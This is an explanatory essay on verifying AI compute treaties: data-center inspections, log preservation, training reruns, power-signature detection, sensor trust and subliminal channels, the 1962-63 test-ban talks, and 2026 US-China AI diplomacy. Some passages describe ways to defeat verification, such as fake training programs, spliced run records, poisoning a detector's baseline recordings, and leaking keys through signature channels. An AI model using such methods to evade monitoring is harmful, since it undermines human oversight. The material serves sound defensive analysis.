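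Next, the inspectors would count the chips, check a sample against the registry, and trace the cables. This establishes how much computing power is present and how many chips can work together. It can't show where any missing chips went, or whether someone has secretly altered the ones that remain.

Inspectors can then compare the number of chips with the building's power and cooling capacity. If a state has declared 100,000 H100s, which draw about 130 megawatts, but the building can power and cool 200 megawatts of equipment, it could support about 54,000 more. The owner may have planned to expand, which is plausible if the spare hall has never contained racks, but much less so if it is full of empty racks with the cables still attached.

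A site's limited power capacity can also help inspectors rule out a large training run. A building that cannot draw more than 10 megawatts can run about 7,700 H100s, which would perform roughly 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% of peak speed. Those chips could not have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP on their own in that time. But they could have passed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in four days, so this argument works only for treaties with high limits.

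### Preserving the records

The most useful records are probably the logs of which jobs ran on which chips, the saved copies of models, and the electricity readings. These may contain valuable secrets, so inspectors would want to leave them on site while preventing the owner from editing them. Inspectors could, for example, compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each file when they arrive, so that any later change would be detectable, and leave the files in a sealed room.

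A fingerprint taken on arrival cannot show that a file was accurate. The owner had a day to falsify the logs, or much longer if it planned the violation carefully. Inspectors can look for contradictions, such as a log that shows idle chips during a week when the utility recorded high power use. They would learn more from the utility's copy of the power records than from the owner's, although a cheating government may control both.

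A data center's owner may have legitimately deleted some records under privacy rules. Inspectors need stored queries to check the answers that an AI model gave to users, and those queries might include medical data or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such data for a short time, perhaps only days. But the draft treaty lets a state delay a visit by six days, and the relevant queries might be gone by then. The two sides could agree to suspend deletion when one makes an accusation. Alternatively, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting party could use the queries' fingerprints to pick a random sample without seeing the contents, and the owner would keep only that sample. They estimate that storing the data adds only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

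### Rerunning a sample of the work

Rerunning declared work is the most direct way to test whether the records are true. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a detailed method for training runs:

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way (called checkpoints).
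3. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips and retrieve their snapshots.
4. For each snapshot, the owner supplies a fingerprint of the transcript that it says produced the snapshot.
5. The two sides securely check that retraining from the transcript would produce that snapshot, and that no other valid transcript would.

A snapshot with no matching transcript is evidence of undeclared training. If every snapshot has a match, inspectors can be fairly confident that the sampled chips did not take part in a large forbidden run over the past few months. Shavit presents this as a high-level design with open problems, and it relies on the firmware being trustworthy.

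To check a training run without repeating all of it, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors pick random pairs of neighboring checkpoints and redo only the training between them. If a run of 10^24 FLOP is divided into 1,000 segments and the owner has falsified 5% of them, rerunning 59 random segments gives a 95% chance of including a false one. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 trusted H100s could do this in less than two days. For a run 100 times larger, rerunning 59 of 1,000 segments would take the same chips almost six months. The owner could keep the segments short by saving checkpoints 100 times as often, but would then have to store 100 times as many.

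*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that reduces the work in another way. It is for customers who pay a company to adapt a model they cannot see. During training, the system records the values passing between groups of the model's layers and sends the customer fingerprints of them. The customer can later choose particular layers and training steps, and a secure enclave repeats only those. A treaty would need something more secure than a commercial enclave, but inspectors could presumably also test one part of a model at a time.

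Random reruns are bad at catching some kinds of fraud. For example, an owner could join records from two training runs and present them as one. Only the segment containing the join would be false, and a random sample of 59 segments out of 1,000 would include it about 6% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters.

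The owner could also submit a fake training program that just copies the expected answer from a file disguised as data, so the rerun would match perfectly. To prevent this, inspectors could require the program to have the normal structure of a training program and make the owner use the data in a random order. They could also check that each checkpoint has memorized its most recent training data, as genuine checkpoints tend to. Baker and colleagues warn that these defenses have had only limited testing and that someone may invent new attacks.

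An honest rerun may not match the original results exactly either, because chips round numbers as they add them and many don't always add them in the same order. Inspectors have to allow for these small differences without letting cheating go undetected. In some training experiments, the random differences were small compared with signs of cheating. Baker and colleagues think exact matches are achievable when models answer queries, for example by using whole-number arithmetic.

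The reruns need machines that neither side can manipulate, in a place where neither can steal the other's models. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Even on such machines, a successful rerun shows only that the declared work could have produced the declared result. Without snapshots or other evidence from the chips, it does not show that those chips did the work at the stated time. A state could have trained the declared model elsewhere and used the declared chips for something forbidden. Ruling this out requires compute accounting, which the owner may try to defeat by claiming to have run the same job more times than it did.

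### Asking the people who were there

Staff can tell inspectors things that nobody wrote down. Baker and colleagues list the people likely to know about each kind of violation. If a state secretly misuses declared chips, the list includes the AI engineers, the people who manage the cluster, the officials who ordered the violation, and any specialists who deceived the monitoring equipment. For an undeclared cluster, it also includes builders, guards, maintenance workers, suppliers and accountants. Inspectors therefore have more people to ask about an undeclared cluster than about the misuse of declared chips.

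Inspectors could ask employees whether the owner's declarations match the work they did. Baker and colleagues suggest a procedure in which an employee reads the relevant declarations on a computer while a representative of each side supervises from a position where neither can see the screen or keyboard. The inspecting party then learns whether the employee noticed a discrepancy, without reading the declarations. If every interview takes the same amount of time, the employer also can't tell which employees had more to say.

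An interview alone is unlikely to prove a violation, because people can be mistaken or have a grudge. It is more useful as a source of leads. For example, if an engineer mentions a project missing from the logs, inspectors have a reason to examine particular racks on particular dates. Interviews that all agree with the declaration are only weak evidence of compliance, since a state can choose loyal staff, keep them ignorant of each other's work and rehearse their answers.

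### Checking a history instead of a snapshot

All of this is easier if reliable records existed before the inspectors asked to come. For example, 5,000 chips at a declared site could train a forbidden model for five days, three weeks before a visit. When inspectors arrived, the same chips could be answering customers' questions, and the owner's logs could falsely show that they had done so all month. The inspectors would have little chance of discovering the training unless someone told them about it.

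If devices at the site had been recording fingerprints of its network traffic, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, and sending them to the inspecting party every hour, the owner would have to produce data that matched the fingerprints from those five days. Inspectors could choose some of that work to rerun and interview the people who were on duty. A day's notice would matter much less, because the owner would have committed itself to its records weeks earlier. If it claimed to have lost the data, inspectors would at least know which days to investigate.

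Power records could provide a similar history, and there is some experimental evidence for this. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of permitted work from recordings of the chip idling or answering queries, then flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes in which Kimpson hid training by alternating it with permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

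Earlier work took the opposite approach and taught programs to recognize training. Kimpson reports that in two 2026 studies, Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98%. But detection fell to between 48% and 88% in the first study and to 43% in the second against one method of disguising training. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection back to at least 98% with an additional test.

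Inspectors would matter in Kimpson's scheme because it depends on honest recordings of permitted work on the owner's chips. If the recordings left out a kind of permitted work, the program could raise so many alarms that everyone would notice the mistake, but if the owner secretly trained a model during the recordings, the program could fail without warning. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm level completely hid one type of disguised training. The program still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, so testing the alarm with ordinary training would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely and also test the alarm with disguised training.

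The conditions in this experiment differed greatly from those in a working data center. Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and he did not test an opponent who adjusts the disguise to fool the detector. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held, 100,000 chips would produce more than 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would presumably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving strangely together.

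Signed histories of AI use are also mostly missing today. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, considers signed proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. It finds that several providers offer the underlying technology, but that Google and Amazon do not offer this proof through their main AI services and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such a feature. It estimates that companies could comply if a regulator required it within two or three years.

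### Protecting models and code

In arms control, managed access means letting inspectors see enough to answer their question while the host conceals the rest. Much of a data center visit needs little concealment because inspectors can count chips, trace cables and read electricity meters without seeing any code, although the layout of a cluster may be a trade secret. Baker and colleagues would follow the IAEA's example and have inspectors read the monitoring devices' logs on site, with the owner watching, to protect against spying through the devices.

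Reruns are more sensitive because they use the model and its training data. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that the openness that would prove compliance may also make a state less secure. If the neutral data center they propose released only a pass or fail result, it would reveal very little, but inspectors would have nothing to follow up if the test was badly designed. Human auditors could revise their tests as they went, but they would also learn more. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much information the auditors receive, or even physically isolating volunteer auditors while they work.

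Such limits protect models better than training techniques. Nobody could memorize a 2-terabyte model, but an auditor might remember a new technique that fits on half a page. A government that fears losing its best ideas may therefore object to human auditors even if it is satisfied they can't steal its models.

A data center may also contain secrets unrelated to AI, especially if it is on a military base. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites when possible. States would then find it harder to justify refusing inspectors, though a state could still hide a cluster on a base because refusal is easier to justify there.

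### Who would do the work

An AI inspectorate would find it hard to recruit the people who understand AI best, because developers can pay far more than international inspectorates do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years of service, so it already loses experienced people. An AI inspectorate would lose such people to AI developers, and they could take knowledge of their new employer's rivals with them.

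The total cost would still be small compared with that of the hardware. A hundred senior engineers at those salaries would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, and $300 million buys only about 10,000 H100s. An international organization may find it harder to justify paying an engineer 20 times as much as the colleague who checks the seals. But technicians can do most of the work, which includes securing a building, counting chips and reading meters, while a few experts design the reruns, examine suspicious code and interview other engineers. The experts would also have to keep revising the procedures, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change every 6 to 24 months.

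Governments could start practicing inspections before they agree on a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections as a late step in building an international AI agency. These would cover only the largest clusters and have to protect trade secrets. The paper treats full inspections as a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came 13 years after the agency was founded.

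Inspectors could look for undeclared chips long before they could reliably reconstruct what declared chips had been doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now. It also cites a framework for auditing AI by Brundage and colleagues. The framework's highest level combines short-notice visits with hardware attestation, destructive tests of chips and continuous monitoring for deception, and Brundage and colleagues describe their highest levels as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

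## Which checks rival governments have accepted, and would accept

A check inside another country needs that country's consent, so governments will choose between devices and inspectors partly by which they resent less. Koopmanschap and Barten treat verification as a question of technical feasibility, but acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop a scheme before technical limits do. The closest historical parallel is the 1962 and 1963 talks on ending nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered to host sealed instruments, hoping the United States would settle for very few inspections.

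### The "black box" dispute

Other countries can easily detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but an underground explosion can look much like an earthquake on a seismograph. According to a National Academies account, experts who met in 1958 proposed a control system with 160 to 170 staffed posts on land, ten ships and on-site inspections. The Soviet government feared that such inspections would help American spies.

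In September 1962, at one of the unofficial Pugwash conferences between scientists from East and West, the British scientists Edward Bullard and William Penney suggested using unstaffed seismic stations. Each station, or "black box", would have sealed recording equipment and be under some form of international control, according to an FAS newsletter. Khrushchev (1962), the Soviet leader, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy on 28 September. He said his government had no doubts about detecting underground tests from a distance, but was willing to accept an arrangement that would remove American doubts.

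In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy welcomed the stations but wanted many more than the two or three Khrushchev had mentioned. He also wanted "a modest number of on-site inspections", because in some cases the recordings would not show what had caused a tremor. A British minister likewise told Parliament in December 1962 that the stations could help to detect tremors and, in the right places, to identify some of them, but that some inspections would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962).

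The two sides then bargained over the number of inspections a year:

| Period | American demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 1962 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explains how the United States arrived at the number of inspections it demanded. Arthur Dean, who had led the American delegation, wrote to deny a Soviet claim that he had offered to settle for three stations and three inspections. The Americans had started from a ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists thought there were at most 60 such tremors a year on Soviet territory, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, so the United States asked for up to 20. It later reduced its demand, partly because research on detection had improved.

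According to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, the final figures of seven and three inspections a year were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. That seems right for the last few steps of the negotiation, although the Americans had started from a calculation. With 60 unidentified tremors a year, seven inspections would have covered 12% of them and three would have covered 5%.

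Better instruments could have made three inspections more useful. If instruments had shown that 54 of the 60 tremors were earthquakes, inspectors could have visited half of the remaining six. The FAS newsletter mentions press reports that the United States might accept fewer than eight inspections if the other elements of verification were "foolproof". Instruments could therefore replace some inspections, but neither Kennedy nor the British government was willing to give up all of them.

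In a second letter, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) proposed that American or international observers also visit the boxes themselves periodically to check them with portable seismometers. He complained that the three sites on offer lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, where the stations would have been most useful for telling earthquakes from explosions. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the sites. He barely changed his position on inspections, writing that he considered them unnecessary and was offering two or three a year only to reach an agreement.

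The two sides also disagreed about who could start an inspection. Under the American draft, an international official would certify that a tremor was unidentified, and the Soviet Union would then have to admit a team. Dean reports that the Soviet side offered "invitational" inspections, in wording that left unclear whether the team would have an unquestioned right to enter. He also remarked that two or three inspections a year would amount to one, because nobody would want to use the last one early in the year and have none left.

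By January 1963 the Americans and Soviets were close enough on instruments for the Americans to suggest sites for automatic stations on their own soil. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the American negotiator stressed that these suggestions did not affect the number of inspections, which the memorandum calls "the key item in the negotiations". The Harvard Crimson reported in March that the talks were stuck between seven inspections and three. The treaty the two sides signed that year banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Ten years later, an entry in the Congressional Record still blamed on-site inspection for the failure to ban underground tests.

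### What governments accepted later

The Soviet government eventually dropped its objection to inspectors. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This was far more intrusive than the seven short visits a year that Khrushchev had refused. Inspection technology had improved since 1963, but the main change was political. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on what AI researchers can learn from nuclear verification, Panda (2026) concludes that politics has usually been a bigger obstacle than technology.

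Panda contrasts the missile treaty with the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996, whose monitoring system is entirely remote. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 337 facilities in that system. It is probably the best example of monitoring by instruments without inspectors, though the negotiators did not intend this. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections to back up the instruments, but they cannot begin until it enters into force, and too few of the required countries have ratified it.

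AI chips are harder to monitor from abroad than nuclear tests. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground in neighboring countries, so a government can learn a lot from seismic stations outside the suspected state. A training run sends no comparable signal across a border. Unless the suspected state allows sensors in its data centers, other governments must rely mainly on satellites, purchase records and spies.

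The IAEA has combined instruments with inspectors for decades. Its seals save labor because inspectors who find a seal unbroken do not have to measure the material behind it again, and its cameras record what happens between visits. Even with this equipment, the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. These totals do not show how many more visits the agency would need without its equipment.

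Andersson Sundén and colleagues also looked for patterns in a database at Uppsala University, which covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They compared treaties in which states inspect each other with treaties that rely on an international institution:

- In bilateral treaties, the two parties inspect each other in 95% of cases, and institutional inspectors appear in only 4.9%. In treaties with more parties, institutional inspectors appear in 47.4%.
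- Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.
- All ten clauses that forbid interference with another country's satellites and similar means of surveillance are in bilateral treaties. So are all seven bans on concealment.

The second finding suggests that governments accept permanent sensors more readily when an institution runs them. An institution can also spread the cost of a sensor network over many members, which may explain part of the difference. But 4.9% of fewer than 99 mechanisms is at most four, so one or two more bilateral treaties with institutional inspectors would have changed the comparison considerably. The database also records the mechanisms written into treaties, which governments do not always use.

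An agreement between the United States and China would be bilateral, at least at first. If it followed the usual pattern, the two countries would inspect each other and use relatively little remote monitoring, which is nearly the opposite of what most AI proposals recommend. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would avoid this pattern by creating a multilateral organization, with automatic triggers for challenge inspections.

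The American draft of 1962 contained an early version of automatic triggers. If an official found that a tremor was unidentified, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors, without any government having to make an accusation. The Soviet Union would not accept the draft. Automatic triggers would make it easier for governments to demand inspections, but a state that wants to keep the right to refuse them will recognize that it is giving up that right.

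### Sensors that neither side can misuse

The negotiators of 1963 never had to settle how two rivals could both trust a sensor that one of them supplies and the other hosts. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, later worked on this problem for seismic stations. The inspecting party needs to know that the host has not altered the readings. The host needs to know that the sensor is sending only the agreed readings, and nothing else it has picked up. There are several ways to protect the messages:

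1. The sensor encrypts everything. The host cannot forge a message, but it cannot read what is leaving its territory either.
2. The sensor sends its readings openly and adds a short code, which it computes from them with a secret key. The host can now read the data, but cannot tell whether the code also hides a message.
3. The sensor signs its readings with a secret key and the host holds the matching public key. The host can read every message and check its signature before letting it out.

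Simmons discovered a weakness in the last method, which is essentially how chip attestation works and appears to satisfy everyone. A valid signature can still carry a secret, through what he called a subliminal channel. Many signature methods use a random number, so the same reading can have a huge number of valid signatures. The supplier could program the sensor to keep generating signatures until the last ten binary digits (bits) of one matched ten bits of secret information. This would take about 1,000 attempts on average, which a computer can make very quickly, and the signature would still pass the host's check.

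In *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998), Simmons recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union count the missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would have needed signed messages that the Americans could not forge, but Simmons showed that such signatures could carry hidden information. Ten hidden bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so one signature could have identified an occupied silo.

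A treaty device in a data center might sign a report every hour. At ten hidden bits per report, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 hours, if it had access to one. A 2-terabyte model would take far longer to leak this way than any treaty is likely to last. The host can close this channel by requiring a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message. It would also have to control when the device sends its messages, since small delays could carry information too.

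This gives governments another reason to prefer simple devices outside the chip. A sensor on a power cable collects little besides power readings, so it has few secrets to leak. A guarantee processor, which reads the data entering and leaving an AI chip, could be used to verify much more about the chip's work, but if someone had tampered with the processor, it could also leak far more of the host's secrets.

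### The transparency dilemma

Simmons's methods can stop a device from sending unauthorized data, but they do not help when the agreed data are themselves revealing. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use a similar problem to explain why arms control is rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may expose the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a war. War on the Rocks applies their argument to AI and notes that the problem is worst when a state cannot learn enough from outside and when permitted and forbidden activities share a building, both of which are true of AI data centers.

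The article compares two older technologies that Vaynman and another researcher, Tristan Volpe, have studied. Missile silos are large, fixed and unlike anything civilian, so satellites can count them without revealing much else. The equipment used to make biological weapons also makes beer and vaccines, and inspectors looking for it may see valuable commercial processes. Partly for this reason, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, though disputes over biodefense and export controls also contributed. An AI data center is large, like a missile silo, but inspectors inside it might learn valuable commercial information, as they might in a vaccine plant.

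Remote monitoring poses the same dilemma. Suppose a site reports its computing load every hour. A rival might see the load rise almost to the maximum, stay there for 90 days and then fall, and conclude that a company had just finished training a new model. *War on the Rocks* points out that outages could also reveal how reliable a country's computing is, and that a rival could combine even narrow reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. The rival could also keep the reports and analyze them years later with better AI.

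Less detailed reporting would reveal less to a rival. If each of 100,000 chips reported every hour, the rival would receive 876 million reports a year. If the site instead sent one daily report on whether it had kept the rules, the rival would receive 365. A daily report might still be quick enough for a large site, but a monthly one would not be, because a large cluster can pass the draft treaty's limit within days. The parties would have to decide how much detection speed to give up for secrecy.

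*Lawfare* is more optimistic and describes cryptographic methods that could reduce how much each side reveals. One state runs an agreed program on its private data and releases only the result and a proof that it ran the right program on the right data. The United States and China could then check each other's compliance without exchanging secrets. *War on the Rocks* proposes also letting the inspected state verify what the other side had collected, kept and passed on. But it calls it a conjecture that anyone could separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets when the opponent is a state.

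These methods would protect secrets at declared sites, where the data come from known machines. They cannot prove anything about a building whose owner denies having any chips. A short visit to look for chips there might reveal less about AI than months of reports would, but inspectors might see other secrets. Kennedy addressed this problem in his second letter, where he conceded that a tremor might come from near a sensitive defense installation. He thought the two sides could resolve it, and he offered to accept reasonable security measures while inspectors were traveling to the site. The draft treaty's limits on what inspectors may report serve a similar purpose.

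An agreement could also require less. The example in *War on the Rocks* is a treaty under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them, without limiting their size. This might be easier to accept than a cap, since each side could keep developing AI while getting some warning of what the other was doing. The treaty would still need a way to find undeclared runs. It would also depend on neither side expecting a small lead to become permanent, since a government that expected this would have little reason to warn its rival.

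### Chinese objections to tracking, and American ones to oversight

China has already objected to hardware that might send information to Americans. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible back doors (hidden functions that give an outsider access or control) in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors and, a few days later, argued publicly against building kill switches into chips.

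The Chinese government may also have had commercial motives, since it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. But its security concern is reasonable. A chip that an American company can locate, and perhaps switch off, could be used as a weapon in a crisis, even if the company says the function is meant to stop smuggling. Nvidia's location software, which reports to the company's servers, may work for export controls, but it would be a poor model for a treaty.

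China is also becoming less dependent on the chips that such functions would cover. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s because it is trying to develop its own chips. With fewer American chips in China, the United States would have less leverage over the country's hardware. If China insisted on its own chips and its own security functions, the United States would have the same doubts about back doors and false reports that China has about Nvidia.

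Not every Chinese expert objects to technical verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University favors tamper-evident records and proofs that would not reveal a model's parameters or training data. American researchers want something similar. Unlike chip tracking, this approach could let owners produce the proof without giving a foreign company a permanent connection to their machines.

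The Chinese state is used to examining AI companies itself. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public. The rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a company while it develops a model. Chinese companies might therefore find inspections less strange than American companies would, but an American inspector would be much harder to accept than a Chinese official.

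In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, is pessimistic about the stronger proposals. Kimmel writes that China may see a deal on computing power as a covert way to contain its rise, and that it has been reluctant to offer the transparency arms control needs. China appears to be building up its nuclear arsenal to match its rivals' before it negotiates, and might do the same with AI. On this view, the choice between devices and inspectors is secondary, because either would require China to accept limits while it is behind.

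The United States has its own objections. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump said during his November visit to China that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A treaty would have to let Chinese inspectors or jointly controlled devices into the data centers of companies such as Google and Microsoft, which sell computing to the American government. Some opponents in Congress could attack the treaty for exposing secrets, and others for leaving too much uncertainty about China. A concession to either group would tend to strengthen the other.

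Devices are probably easier for both governments to accept than resident inspectors, provided the devices are simple, report very little and do not belong to the other side. China may find American functions inside chips it owns harder to accept than an occasional visit. The test-ban talks suggest that the two governments could agree on devices first and still disagree over how many visits to suspected sites to allow.

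### Where the talks stood after Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments spent much of 2026 arranging to talk about AI. An AI safety dialogue was one of the main results of the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that disputes over intent, access and verification could disrupt the dialogue. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic.

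In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither arrangement included verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The article classes both as confidence-building measures, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and finds little interest among the great powers in new arms control. The New START nuclear treaty had expired in February.

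The incident channel was still not operating shortly before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. VOA (2026) reported that Bessent expected the talks to cover how the two countries could warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced AI. Sharing test methods could eventually help with verification, since inspectors need agreed tests, but it does not give either side access to the other's data centers. A channel may also fail during a crisis. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect a call from the American defense secretary during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, although the two countries had a crisis telephone link.

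The most concrete result on AI from Shenzhen was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent announced it on television, but according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. According to TechRadar, neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If Trump and Xi discussed verification, they have not announced any result. The understanding would be unusually hard to verify, because an inspector who counted every chip in a military data center would still not know whether an officer had made a particular decision.

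Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. Five days after the summit, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include American and Chinese scholars. They examine how to turn goals for AI governance into claims that someone can check, and describe three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They do not propose that any one of these replace the others. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust, and say that acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and work with public authorities and companies.

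Panda likewise proposes an exchange between verification experts, and wants the technical work to start even if an agreement seems unlikely. A precedent is the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Twenty-five years earlier, the two governments had failed to agree on whether to allow seven inspections or three.
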